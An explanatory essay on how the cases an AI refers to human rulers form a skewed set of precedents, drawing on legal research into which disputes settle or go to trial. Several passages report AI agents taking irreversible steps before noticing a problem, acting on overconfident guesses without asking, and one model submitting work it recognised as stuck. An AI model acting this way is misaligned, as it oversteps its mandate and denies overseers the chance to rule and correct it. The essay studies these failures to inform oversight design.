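# Selection Effects in Which Novel Cases Reach Human Rulers

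## How human rulings guide an AI, and which cases never get one

A precedent is a past ruling that guides decisions in later, similar cases. Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States use precedents, and several researchers have proposed that AI systems should too. In such a system, the AI follows its written rules when they give an answer. When it meets a novel case, meaning one that its existing rules and precedents do not clearly settle, it sends the case to a human ruler, who may be a person or a panel. This step is called a referral. The system stores the ruling with the facts of the case, and the AI applies it to similar cases later.

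Human rulings are attractive as a guide for AI because nobody can write a complete rulebook. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of ways to use law in the design of AI, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) say that law and other specifications will inevitably give incomplete guidance in some situations, and they list collections of past decisions among the possible remedies. They add that AI systems cannot yet make the complex value judgments that full legal reasoning from cases requires. This is one reason to keep a human as the judge.

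Human rulers see only the cases that reach them, and these are not a random sample of all cases. Legal scholars have long known the same about disputes that go to trial, though a referral system selects cases in its own ways.

### From ruling to precedent

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) built a system for the second half of the arrangement, in which stored rulings are used to decide new cases. The system first retrieves past cases whose text resembles the new one, measuring similarity by the distance between a language model's numerical representations of the texts. A person or a language model then marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable, and the system combines the precedents' rulings into a decision.

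They tried this on two tasks: keeping or removing comments in three Reddit communities, and rating the toxicity of social media posts as two groups of people would rate them. Compared with written guidelines, precedents raised accuracy significantly in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people applied them and by 20.8 to 32.9 points when language models did. The gain in those four groups depended on the precedents being binding, since people who read them and then decided freely did not do significantly better than people with guidelines.

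This is good evidence that precedents can work, but it comes from favourable conditions. Chen and Zhang drew their precedents at random from a body of cases that already had decisions or ratings, so common kinds of case were likely to be common among the precedents too. A system that waits for referrals has no such guarantee. Their results also hint at what happens when the record is thin. With few retrieved cases, even a perfect choice among them sometimes could not produce the right decision, because none of them pointed that way. (An alternative is to write cases on purpose and have people judge them, as Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose.)

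### Precedent in law and examples in AI

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), by the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo, is the fullest comparison of the two fields. Caputo argues that judging and AI alignment, the work of making AI systems follow human values, share a structure. A judge with a new case looks to statutes and then to precedents, finds a pattern in them, and extends it to the facts. An AI model finds statistical patterns in its training data and extends them to a new prompt. Like precedent in law, training data in AI both constrains the next decision and makes it possible.

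Several rules may fit every past decision but lead to different outcomes in the next case. Judges then choose among them by appeal to justice, policy or principle, and publish reasons that later judges can use. According to Caputo, alignment addresses the same problem for AI.

Caputo takes from the legal theorist Cass Sunstein the point that any two cases are alike, and unlike, in infinitely many ways, so comparing them requires deciding which likenesses matter. One of Caputo's examples concerns protections on internet services. To test whether age matters, a model can generate copies of one case that differ only in the user's age, and people can rule on each copy. If their rulings differ between minors and adults, the AI has evidence that age is a dividing line. But this requires rulings on both sides of the line. If people ruled only on the cases about minors, their rulings would be equally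 consistent with a rule for minors and a rule for everybody.

Caputo recommends supplementing an AI's principles with human decisions from many contexts and cultures, and thinks that more diverse examples teach a value better. He also concedes that examples cannot cover nearly all possible situations, and so wants public deliberation about which similarities should count. His advice on diversity assumes that somebody chooses the examples, but in a referral system, whether a case reaches a human depends on reasons other than diversity.

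### Where a case drops out

Suppose a housing company uses an AI to answer its mail. A woman writes that her father, a tenant, is sedated in hospital after a fall. She suspects his carer of entering the flat at night and asks for the past month's electronic door log. Under the company's rules, tenants can see their own logs and the police can see them with a warrant, but the rules don't cover requests from a tenant's family. A manager at the company is the human ruler, and she is plainly the person who should decide this.

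The AI may never notice that the request is novel. For example, if the daughter is on file as an emergency contact and a rule allows staff to discuss repairs with emergency contacts, the AI might stretch that rule and send the log. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave AI agents a tool for asking a simulated human. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex raised 14.0% of the gaps with the simulated human and Claude Opus 4.6 raised 61.2%. On the programming tasks, no model raised more than 36.2%. Many gaps became apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could read the task but not explore the database.

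Newer models do much better. On the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in early December 2026, the top model scores about 80 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38. But every gap in the benchmark has a single objective answer, and the task fails without it. The daughter's request isn't missing an answer of that kind, and the AI can complete it smoothly.

An AI may also notice a problem too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one to carry out and one to leave alone. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents took an irreversible step, such as cancelling a flight, before they recognised the problem.

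Even when the AI sees at once that no rule fits, it may be confident that it knows what the manager would say. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, point out that whenever an agent acts, it implicitly decides not to ask. In their model, the AI estimates its chance of matching the human's preference and asks only if the estimate falls below a threshold. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, the best threshold is 75%. An AI that puts its chance at 90% will therefore send the log, even if the true figure is 60% and the manager should have been asked. Across eight AI models, several of them small, 66% of the combinations of model and test condition showed this kind of overconfidence.

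An AI can remain confident in the cases where a record of human rulings would be most useful. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), accuracy fell on modern statutory cases while the systems' average confidence stayed between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reports that misplaced confidence reduced referrals in a code-writing test, where the AI asked for help less often as confident errors became more common. Even an AI that doubts its work may not ask for help. Trinh and colleagues found that in 45% of one class of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

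Once the log has gone out, the case can reach the manager only if somebody complains. The daughter has no reason to, since she got what she wanted, her father is sedated, and the carer doesn't know what the AI did. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a widely deployed language model that runs on users' own devices, found that its confident errors looked just like its confident correct answers, so users had no cue to object. A better-informed user would help with questions of fact, but not in this case, because only the daughter knows what the AI did, and she gained from it.

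Perhaps the daughter confronts the carer, and the carer complains. The complaint form accepts only tenants, so the support desk closes the file. Or the company apologises and pays her something, and the matter ends there. Automatic filters can be just as strict. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an AI agent judged 60 cases and got 39 right. The researchers then tested a rule that sent a case to a human if the agent asked for review, or if it contradicted a separate classifier whose score was far from the middle. The rule picked out two cases. Both were errors by the agent, but the other 19 errors would have gone through without human review.

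Finally, the manager may make a ruling that never guides later cases. She answers the AI's query with "not without asking him first", the AI carries on, and her reply stays in a message thread. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly defines escalation as suspending the run, notifying the human and resuming when the answer arrives. That process finishes the task, but the answer becomes a precedent only if a designer adds a step to make it one.

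### The docket and the target population

The docket is the set of cases that receive a ruling. If nobody records the ruling, the case is still technically on the docket, but the AI cannot learn from it. The target population is all cases to which the precedents will later apply. In the example, this is every future request from a relative for a tenant's records. A selection effect is a systematic difference between the docket and the target population caused by how cases get onto the docket.

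A little arithmetic shows where the difference comes from. A case has two ways to reach the manager, a question from the AI beforehand or a complaint afterwards. Let *a* be the chance that the AI asks, *c* the chance that somebody complains if it does not, *s* the chance that the complaint survives screening, and *k* the chance that the ruling enters the record. The chance that the case ends up as a usable precedent is then

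[*a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × *s*] × *k*.

Suppose the AI asks about 5% of relatives' requests of every kind, half of all complaints survive, and the company records 90% of rulings. Suppose also that complaints arise in 40% of cases where the disclosure angers someone and 1% of cases where it angers nobody. The formula then gives a case about a 22% chance of becoming a precedent if the disclosure angers someone and 5% if it doesn't. That is more than a fourfold difference, even though the AI treats both kinds of case alike. The selection effect comes from this difference in chances. If every kind of case had the same chance, even a very low one, the docket would be small but would tend to resemble the target population.

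Selection may cause skew, a harmful gap between the rule an AI infers from the docket and the rule it would infer if humans had ruled on a random sample of the target population.

Skew is hard to detect because nobody knows what the human would have ruled in the cases that dropped out. In many prediction problems, the correct answer eventually becomes known. One of the data sets that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use, for example, covers hotel bookings, and each guest either cancelled or did not. The fraud researchers could count the 19 errors that escaped review because their cases came with known answers. The door log case has no such answer, because nobody asked the manager whether she would approve of sending a sedated man's records to his daughter. Learning later that the carer was a thief, or entirely honest, would not show how the manager would have ruled.

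### Correct rulings and a wrong rule

Whether the docket is unusual, whether the individual rulings are right, and whether the AI draws the right rule from them are three separate questions. A careless manager can make bad rulings on a docket that mirrors the target population perfectly. A very unusual docket can also do no damage. For instance, a docket of close calls may locate the decision standard, the line between cases decided one way and cases decided the other, more precisely than a random sample of the same size.

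Correct rulings can mislead people when they come from an unrepresentative set of cases. Imagine 100 requests from relatives for door logs. In 70 of them, the tenant is unconscious or otherwise out of reach, and the manager would approve if asked. In the other 30, the tenant is at home and could have been consulted, and the manager would refuse. The AI grants all 100 without asking. Tenants who are out of reach do not complain. Of the 30 who were at home, 12 find out and complain. The manager hears those 12 cases and correctly rules in each that the AI should not have sent the log.

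The AI now has 12 precedents, all refusals, and infers that relatives may not have door logs. In the next 100 requests with the same mix, it will wrongly refuse 70. A random sample of 12 would probably have had about eight approvals and four refusals, and the approvals would have matched the cases where the tenant could not be reached.

Reviewing the manager's work would not uncover the mistake, because a second panel could reread all 12 files and confirm every ruling. More complaints of the same sort would only make the AI more confident in its rule. Written reasons would help somewhat. If the manager had written that the tenant was at home and nobody had asked him, the AI could have limited the precedent to tenants who can answer. It would still have no ruling for the others, who are most of the people the rule will affect.

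## Predicting which disputes are tried and which are settled

Courts never rule on most of the disputes they could decide. A plaintiff (the person who sues) and a defendant (the person sued) can settle by agreeing on a payment, which ends the dispute without a judge or jury deciding who was right. Only disputes that don't settle can become precedents. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) presented a model for predicting which disputes those are, and lawyers and economists have argued about it ever since.

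Settlement rates vary widely from place to place. In a review, *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee (2025) put the rate at about two-thirds in the United States and often at 20% or lower elsewhere. In *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017) found a rate of 84% for New York state court cases between 2004 and 2013 in which the plaintiff's lawyer worked for a share of the winnings.

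For an AI system that learns from human rulings, this theory applies most directly to cases that begin with a complaint, because a complainant and a company can settle just as litigants can. The questions an AI refers to humans before it acts need a separate explanation, because the AI has nobody to bargain with.

### The Priest and Klein model

The model places each dispute on a line at a point y, which measures how bad the defendant's conduct was. The decision standard, y*, is a fixed point on the same line. The plaintiff would win at trial if y is at or above y*; otherwise the defendant would. Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, give the example of a car accident on a road with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, where y is the driver's true speed and y* is 30.

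Both sides know the standard, but neither knows y exactly. The plaintiff's estimate is y_p = y + ε_p, and the defendant's is y_d = y + ε_d. The errors ε_p and ε_d are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so a larger σ means larger misjudgments on average. Each side allows for its own possible error and estimates the probability that the plaintiff would win at trial. The plaintiff's estimate of this probability is P_p, and the defendant's is P_d.

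Then comes the bargaining. Let J be the damages that the court would award. A trial would cost the plaintiff C_p and the defendant C_d, while settling would cost them S_p and S_d. The plaintiff will accept no less than P_p × J − C_p + S_p, which is what she expects from a trial after allowing for the costs of each route. The defendant will pay no more than P_d × J + C_d − S_d. If her minimum is higher than his maximum, no deal can satisfy both and the case goes to trial. Writing C for the two trial costs together and S for the two settlement costs together, this happens when

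P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J.

The left side is how much higher the plaintiff rates her chance of winning than the defendant does. The right side is the money the parties would together save by settling, as a share of the damages. Priest and Klein took this condition from earlier work by William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould. It assumes that the parties always find a deal if one exists, but real negotiators sometimes fail to.

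Suppose that the damages are $100,000, a trial would cost each side $15,000, and settling would cost each side $5,000. The threshold, (C − S)/J, is then 20%. In one of the two pairs of estimates that Klerman and Lee give, the plaintiff's estimate of the facts falls exactly on the decision standard. She puts her chance of winning at 50%, since she is as likely to have erred in one direction as in the other. The defendant's estimate is one standard deviation lower, so he puts her chance at 16%. The gap of 34 percentage points exceeds the threshold. She wants at least $40,000 to settle and he will pay at most $26,000, so they go to trial.

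Now move both estimates down the line by two standard deviations. The plaintiff puts her chance at 2.2% and the defendant puts it at 0.1%. They disagree about the facts exactly as much as before, but they nearly agree about who would win. The gap is 2.1 points, and they settle. (As Klerman and colleagues point out, the model assumes that the plaintiff can credibly threaten a trial even with almost no chance of winning. A real plaintiff might simply give up.)

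The same is true of the speeding driver. If her true speed was 50, she may remember 45 and the plaintiff may estimate 55, but both know that she broke the limit. If her true speed was 30, errors of the same size give estimates of 25 and 35, so each side expects to win.

With a threshold of 20%, a dispute exactly on the standard goes to trial 32% of the time. For such a dispute, each side's probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a trial occurs when the plaintiff's exceeds the defendant's by more than 20 points. The chance of trial falls to about 9% for a dispute two standard deviations from the standard and about 1% at three. Close cases are therefore much more likely to produce a ruling than clear ones, although most close cases also settle.

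### Five claims about the cases that go to trial

Priest and Klein's article is famous for the prediction that plaintiffs will win half of all trials. This simplifies what they wrote and omits four other claims, which Klerman and Lee separate as follows.

| Hypothesis | Claim | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. | Proved for the model, and true in almost every rival model |
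| Fifty-percent limit | As both sides become perfectly accurate, plaintiffs' share of trial victories approaches 50%. | Proved for the model when both sides have equal stakes |
| Fifty-percent bias | Plaintiffs' share of trial victories is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial. | Depends on the mix of disputes and the accuracy of the parties |
| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of trials. | Proved for the model as the parties become perfectly accurate |
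| No inferences | The share of trials that plaintiffs win reveals nothing about the law or the judges. | False under many plausible assumptions |

In 1984, Priest and Klein argued for their hypotheses with graphs and simulations. In *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, Lee and Klerman (2016) proved that the trial selection, fifty-percent limit and asymmetric stakes hypotheses hold for many different mixes of disputes.

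As σ shrinks, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches fifty percent because the parties disagree about the winner only in disputes very near the standard. Within a narrow enough strip around the standard, about as many disputes lie on one side as on the other, whatever the mix elsewhere. But in this limit almost every dispute settles, so almost no trials remain to observe.

With a settlement rate of two-thirds, the parties must often misjudge their cases, so the limit is a poor guide to what American courts see. Priest and Klein believed these courts were close to the limit because only about 1% of cases went to trial, and they inferred that the other 99% had settled. But judges end many cases without a trial by ruling on a motion, a formal request from one side. Priest and Klein also put the threshold, (C − S)/J, at one third, because American plaintiffs' lawyers commonly charge a third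 of whatever the client receives. As Klerman and Lee note, such a lawyer takes the same third from a settlement, so the fee adds nothing to the difference between C and S.

Away from the limit, the tendency for close cases to go to trial can push the win rate away from 50%. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputes, plaintiffs would lose 500 that lie two standard deviations from the decision standard and win 500 that lie three standard deviations from it. With the 20% threshold, about 46 of the losing cases go to trial but only about 7 of the winning ones, so plaintiffs win about 13% of trials. Someone who read only the verdicts would conclude that such claims usually fail, even though every verdict is right and plaintiffs would win half of all the disputes.

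Under the no inferences hypothesis, nobody could learn about a rule from the share of cases that each side wins. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, showed that such inferences may be possible in Priest and Klein's model and in its main rivals. Because selection is only partial, a change in the law or in the quality of the disputes can still affect win rates. Their later review cites a study of employment discrimination by Peter Siegelman and John Donohue, who expected weaker claims in recessions, when dismissed workers struggle to find new jobs and have more reason to sue. Plaintiffs' win rate fell in recessions, whereas it would have stayed the same if selection had hidden every change in quality.

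Gelbach (2013) argues in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* that Klerman and Lee are too optimistic. Their results require certain conditions, and it is hard to tell models that meet those conditions from models that don't. Gelbach says that assuming the conditions hold is little different from assuming that selection causes no trouble. The employment study is a reason to reject the strongest form of Priest and Klein's claim, but it doesn't answer this objection, because the researchers had outside information about which way quality was likely to move. A company that saw more rulings go against its AI would usually not know whether the AI had got worse, the human rulers had become stricter, or the support desk had begun to settle different complaints.

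### What happens when one side has more to lose

The calculations so far assume that the defendant would lose exactly what the plaintiff would gain, which is often untrue. A doctor who loses a malpractice case also loses reputation, and a repeat player, who expects many similar cases, will find that the precedent affects those cases too.

Suppose that losing would cost the defendant twice the damages, or $200,000. In the close case above, he still puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%, but he will now pay up to $42,000 to avoid a trial. She will accept $40,000, so they settle a case that would otherwise have produced a ruling. He will still go to trial when he is confident of winning. If she puts her chance at 30% and he puts it at 2%, she wants at least $20,000 and he will pay at most $14,000. Because of his extra stake, the defendant settles cases he might lose, so the cases left for trial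 are those he expects to win.

There is little evidence from modern courts that the parties' stakes affect plaintiffs' win rate. Klerman and Lee report that Daniel Kessler and colleagues compared many types of case and found that plaintiffs' win rate was 3.8% lower where defendants had more at stake, but the result was only borderline statistically significant. Researchers seldom know what an individual litigant has at stake, so they guess from the type of case.

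### When one side knows more

In Priest and Klein's model, both sides have equally good information. But a surgeon usually knows more than the patient about what happened during an operation. Several economists have built models in which one side knows the plaintiff's true chance of winning and the other knows only how such chances are distributed across cases. The cases that go to trial in these models can be very different from those in Priest and Klein's.

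In Lucian Bebchuk's 1984 model, the less informed side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose the patient makes a demand and the surgeon, who knows the truth, can pay or refuse. A surgeon who would probably lose at trial pays, while one who would probably win refuses and goes to trial. Keith Hylton concluded in 1993 that the better-informed side will generally win more often at trial.

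Steven Shavell reduced the idea to two types of defendant in 1996. Suppose half of the accused surgeons were careless and would lose 80% of the time at trial, while the other half were careful and would lose 20%. Damages are $100,000, a trial costs each side $10,000, and settling costs nothing. The patient can demand $30,000, which every surgeon will pay, or $90,000, which only careless surgeons will pay, and take the careful ones to trial. The larger demand gives her $50,000 on average, so she makes it. Only the careful surgeons then go to trial, so plaintiffs win 20% of trials, compared with the 50% they would have won if every case had been tried.

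If careful surgeons would lose 35% of the time, plaintiffs would win 35% of trials. Shavell concludes that any frequency of plaintiff victory at trial is possible. Gelbach later proved that this holds even when neither side knows more than the other and both have similar, very accurate beliefs. Priest and Klein's 50% therefore depends on special features of their model.

In another model, which Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde published in 1986, the informed side makes the offer. Klerman and Lee adapted it to disputes over who would win. Gelbach gives the resulting chance of trial, when the defendant is the informed side, as

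1 − exp(−(1 − q)/K),

where q is the plaintiff's true chance of winning and K is the two sides' trial costs divided by the damages. With the surgeons' costs, K is 0.2. A case that the plaintiff would win 80% of the time then goes to trial 63% of the time, and a case that she would win 20% of the time goes to trial 98% of the time. There is no special place for close cases here. The stronger the informed side's case, the more likely a trial becomes.

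Real disputes usually fall between these extremes, since each side knows something that the other does not. In 2018, Klerman and colleagues analysed such disputes, assuming that the two sides' information overlaps because both are looking at the same events, and adding explicit rules for bargaining. In most of the outcomes they studied, close cases were again the most likely to go to trial, but plaintiffs did not necessarily win half of them. If one side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it settles nearly all of the cases that it would probably lose and goes to trial in cases that lean slightly its way. One side can therefore win well over half of the trials even though the cases tried are close.

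The difference between the models would matter to the housing company with the door logs. Suppose its support desk can pay tenants to withdraw complaints before the manager hears them. The company can look up what its AI sent, to whom and on what grounds, while a tenant may know only that a relative has seen the log. If the desk pays whenever the manager would probably rule against the AI, she will hear mostly weak complaints. She will therefore mostly approve of what the AI did, and it will learn to send logs more freely. Without the payments, she would also hear the strong complaints, and the AI could learn from her rulings to refuse relatives altogether. To predict which side the complaints that reach the manager will favor, a designer needs to know who has the information and who can end a complaint early.

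### Comparing tried cases with settled ones

The best test of selection is to find out who deserved to win each settled case and then compare the settled cases with those that went to trial. Researchers can rarely do this, because a settlement usually leaves no record of the merits.

Medical malpractice is an exception, because insurers keep detailed files. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) had physicians review a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers to judge whether an injury occurred and whether a medical error caused it. Claims without an error went to trial 23% of the time, compared with 10% for claims with an error. By a rough calculation from these figures, claims without an error made up 37% of injury claims but 57% of those that went to trial.

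Trials alone would have given a poor picture of malpractice claims. Plaintiffs won 21% of verdicts but received money in 61% of claims that ended out of court. Claims without an error were more than twice as likely to go to trial as claims with one, yet most did not look much like Priest and Klein's close calls. The reviewers considered only 85 of these 515 claims to be close. The higher trial rate fits the models in which doctors know more than patients, but it could also mean that doctors had more at stake.

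The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the reviewers could see how each claim had ended. The researchers told them to ignore this, but a verdict for the doctor may still have made an error look less likely, and doctors won most trials. Reviewers also agreed only moderately well about errors, and a medical error is not the same as legal negligence. Still, knowing the verdict would have to influence reviewers very strongly to produce the whole gap between 10% and 23%.

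Trials may also go wrong. When the reviewers found an error and the claim went to trial, the plaintiff won only 43% of the time. *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"* (Studdert and Mello, 2007) used the same 1,452 claims and found that a trial verdict was the strongest predictor that a claim with merit would go unpaid. Juries may have made mistakes, or the claims with merit that reached them may have been unusually hard to prove, and the outcomes alone may not show which.

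Settled cases usually have no verdict, but some records from thirteenth-century England include verdicts for them. Victims of crime or their relatives prosecuted the accused themselves, and they often settled for a payment. After 1239, judges began to send many of the accused to a jury even after a settlement. The juries did not need a prosecutor because they were local men who had to find out the facts for themselves. In a case from 1247, Ivo Quarel settled with the victim he had wounded, but the jury still reported that he was guilty, and he had to promise the king forty marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money.

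Klerman (2012), in *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation*, used cases from 1239 to 1263, when defendants might still have expected a settlement to protect them. Juries found the defendant guilty as charged in 82% of 60 settled cases and 37% of 123 litigated ones, so guilty defendants tended to settle. The 2025 review by Klerman and Lee reverses these two percentages, but its later remark that prosecutors won few of their trials fits only the order in the original study. Juries found the defendant innocent in 74% of the cases that prosecutors dropped without settling.

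Partial guilt was more common in the litigated cases, at 30% against 8%. A jury might, for instance, convict a man of beating somebody but clear him of theft. Such verdicts lie between two dividing lines, with innocence on one side and full guilt on the other. Their frequency at trial somewhat supports the idea that cases near a dividing line are harder to settle.

The study's main weakness is that more than half of the settled cases in the records have no verdict. If every defendant in those cases was innocent, the share of settled cases with a full conviction would fall from 82% to 38%, and the difference would disappear. Klerman thinks this unlikely, because clerks carefully recorded innocent verdicts in the cases that prosecutors dropped. The difference could also have arisen because juries took a settlement as a sign of guilt, but that would have been reasonable only if guilty people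 really were more likely to settle, which is itself a selection effect.

Klerman could not tell whether the model based on unequal stakes or the one based on unequal information explained the pattern. Defendants had more at stake, because a conviction usually meant a fine to the king, from which the prosecutor gained nothing. They also probably knew more, since they tended to have higher status and many prosecutors had not seen the crime. Both models predict that defendants will do better in litigated cases than in settled ones.

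In the theft cases from the same records, selection worked in the direction Priest and Klein's model predicts. Juries convicted 56% of defendants in litigated cases, while the conviction rate in settled cases was 75%. A researcher with only the trial records would have counted theft as evidence against the model, because it predicts a conviction rate below half at trial when defendants have more at stake.

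*Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) compared settlements with judgments in New York, where courts have since 1957 required lawyers who work for a share of the winnings to report what their clients received. The average settlement was very close to the average judgment when the latter included trials that plaintiffs lost, and the amounts had a similar spread. One interpretation is that selection effects are small or nonexistent. All existing models predicted some selection, so the researchers had to build a new model without it.

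This is a real exception, but it concerns money. A claim with a 50% chance of winning $200,000 is worth as much, on average, as a certain claim for $100,000, but the certain claim would leave a court almost nothing to decide. Settled and litigated cases could therefore match in value but raise different questions, and the questions matter for precedents. There is also conflicting evidence about money. Klerman and Lee cite Leandra Lederman's study of US Tax Court cases, in which disputes over larger sums were more likely to go to trial.

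### Testing the models without the settled cases

Most researchers have had only trial results to work with. Many have tested whether plaintiffs win 50% of trials, and nearly all have found that they do not. This is a weak test because the 50% prediction applies only when stakes are equal and the parties almost never misjudge a case.

A better approach is to see how win rates change as trials become rarer. Waldfogel's *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (1993) compared trial rates with plaintiffs' win rates across different judges and types of case. Plaintiffs won close to half of trials where few cases, around 10%, were tried, but their win rates varied widely where trials were common. This is roughly what one would expect if the parties predicted outcomes accurately enough to keep clear cases out of court. Waldfogel also used the model to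 estimate that plaintiffs had more at stake in contract and property cases, and that defendants had more at stake in cases about accidents and other injuries. These estimates assume that the model is right, so they are not independent evidence for it.

Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, tried to answer this objection. They gathered separate evidence about the decision standard, the parties' uncertainty and the balance of stakes, and compared it with what the model implied, given both trial rates and win rates. The model fitted four of their six types of case.

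Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, analysed about half a million observations from civil courts in Taiwan, whose legal system is very different from that of the United States. Fewer than 25% of cases there settle, lawyers are less common, and the two sides cannot demand large amounts of evidence from each other before trial. Plaintiffs' win rates moved toward 50% as trial rates fell, and there was less support for models in which only one side has private information. Chang and Hubbard call their evidence strongly suggestive but not conclusive. The weaker support for one-sided models is somewhat surprising, because limited evidence-sharing ought to leave one side better informed more often.

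The malpractice claims and the Taiwanese cases thus point toward different models. The two results are compatible, since doctors may have an advantage over patients that neither party has over the other in an ordinary commercial dispute. But the difference is a reason not to use one model for every kind of complaint.

Selection does not guarantee that human rulers will see mainly hard cases. Priest and Klein's reasoning suggests that easy disputes will settle and leave the hard ones for the courts, especially the appeal courts. But many judges say that only about 10% of their cases are hard. Fischman (2020), in *How Many Cases Are Easy?*, looked for a way to check, starting from the premise that reasonable judges should not disagree about an easy case. When judges disagree, either the case is hard or at least one of them has made a clear error. For any given error rate, the amount of disagreement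 therefore limits how many cases can be easy.

Fischman applied this to two US federal appeal courts. In asylum appeals in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, judges disagreed widely, so there must have been many hard cases, many clear errors, or both. Votes in labour and environmental cases in the District of Columbia Circuit were consistent with 90% of cases being easy and 1% of decisions being clear errors. Agreement cannot prove that a case was easy, because judges may share a mistaken view. But most of the District of Columbia Circuit cases could have been easy, even though every dispute had the chance to settle and had already been through an earlier decision.

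## Choosing when the AI should ask a human

When an AI decides a case without asking, the case ends without a human ruling, just as it does when parties settle. The causes differ, though. In Priest and Klein's model, a trial requires disagreement, so two parties who both put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% will settle, however unsure they are. An AI has nobody to disagree with, so whether it refers a case depends on its own uncertainty, and at 50% it should usually ask.

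Overconfidence is more dangerous in an AI than in a litigant because the AI has no opponent. An overconfident plaintiff faces a defendant with his own estimate, and their disagreement can bring the case to court. When an AI is overconfident, nobody holds the opposite view, so the case doesn't reach a human. Litigants also pay for their own trials, whereas a referral takes up a manager's time, which the AI will ignore unless the designer makes the AI account for it.

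### A rule based on uncertainty

Let p be the AI's probability that the manager would permit an action, L the loss from a mistake and c the cost of asking. Assume for now that acting wrongly and refusing wrongly are equally bad. If the AI acts, its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it refuses, its expected loss is p × L. It would choose the smaller of the two, so deciding alone costs min(p, 1 − p) × L on average. Asking costs c and removes the risk of a mistake, because the manager's answer is the very thing the AI was trying to predict. The AI should therefore ask when

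min(p, 1 − p) × L > c.

If a mistake is ten times as bad as asking a question (L = 10c), the AI asks whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.9. If it is a hundred times as bad, the AI asks whenever p is between 0.01 and 0.99. If a mistake is less than twice as bad as asking, the AI never asks, even when p is 0.5.

This is the same rule Chow proposed in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer, with c/L as the penalty for declining. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes Chow's rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's 75% threshold corresponds to L = 4c.

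In practice, one kind of mistake is usually worse than the other. Suppose the loss from wrongly sending a door log is 100c and the loss from wrongly refusing one is 10c. The AI should then ask whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.99. It will send a log without asking only when it is at least 99% sure that sending is right, but it will refuse one when it is 90% sure that refusing is right. Even if its probabilities are accurate, up to a tenth of its unreviewed refusals could be wrong, and the manager won't see them unless somebody complains.

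The human may also make mistakes. Lin and colleagues describe a more general approach, called learning to defer, in which the AI asks only if its own expected loss exceeds the human's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. Asking a manager is less worthwhile when she answers in ten seconds between meetings, because she may say something she would take back after reading the file.

Some questions only narrow down what a person wants. For these, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have the AI simulate the possible answers, estimate how well it would do after each, and average the results by how likely each answer is. The AI asks the question if this average beats the expected result of acting now by more than the cost of asking. They tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, with a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much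 as a correctly guessed animal. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One of those alternatives was to ask whenever confidence fell below a fixed level. That approach is weak because, by the formula above, a level of 90% is right only when L = 10c.

When an agent works in many steps, asking can become less useful along the way. Lin and colleagues point out that two runs may be equally likely to fail, but a quick question could rescue only one of them because the other has already taken an irreversible step. L should therefore be the loss that an answer can still prevent. Once the log has gone to the daughter, the manager cannot get it back, so by this measure the AI should not ask the manager. Yet the manager's ruling would help with the next request. The rule includes only an answer's value in the present case, so a designer who wants precedents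 needs a separate reason to refer cases that would set them.

### Close cases and costly cases

Suppose the AI receives 1,000 requests from relatives. In 800 clear requests, it estimates a 95% chance that the manager would approve, and in the other 200, which are close, it estimates a 50% chance. A mistake causes a loss of 10c in 900 of the 1,000 requests and 100c in the other 100. Each of these two groups is 80% clear requests and 20% close ones.

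The AI asks about all 200 close requests. For a clear request, the expected loss from deciding alone is 0.5c if the stakes are ordinary and 5c if they are high, so the AI asks about only the 80 high-stakes ones. The manager therefore rules on 280 cases. Close cases are 20% of the requests but 71% of the docket, and high-stakes cases are 10% of the requests but 36% of the docket. The docket contains none of the 720 clear, ordinary requests that make up most of the AI's work.

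In Priest and Klein's model, close disputes are also more likely to go to trial, as are disputes over larger sums, where the cost of a trial matters less.

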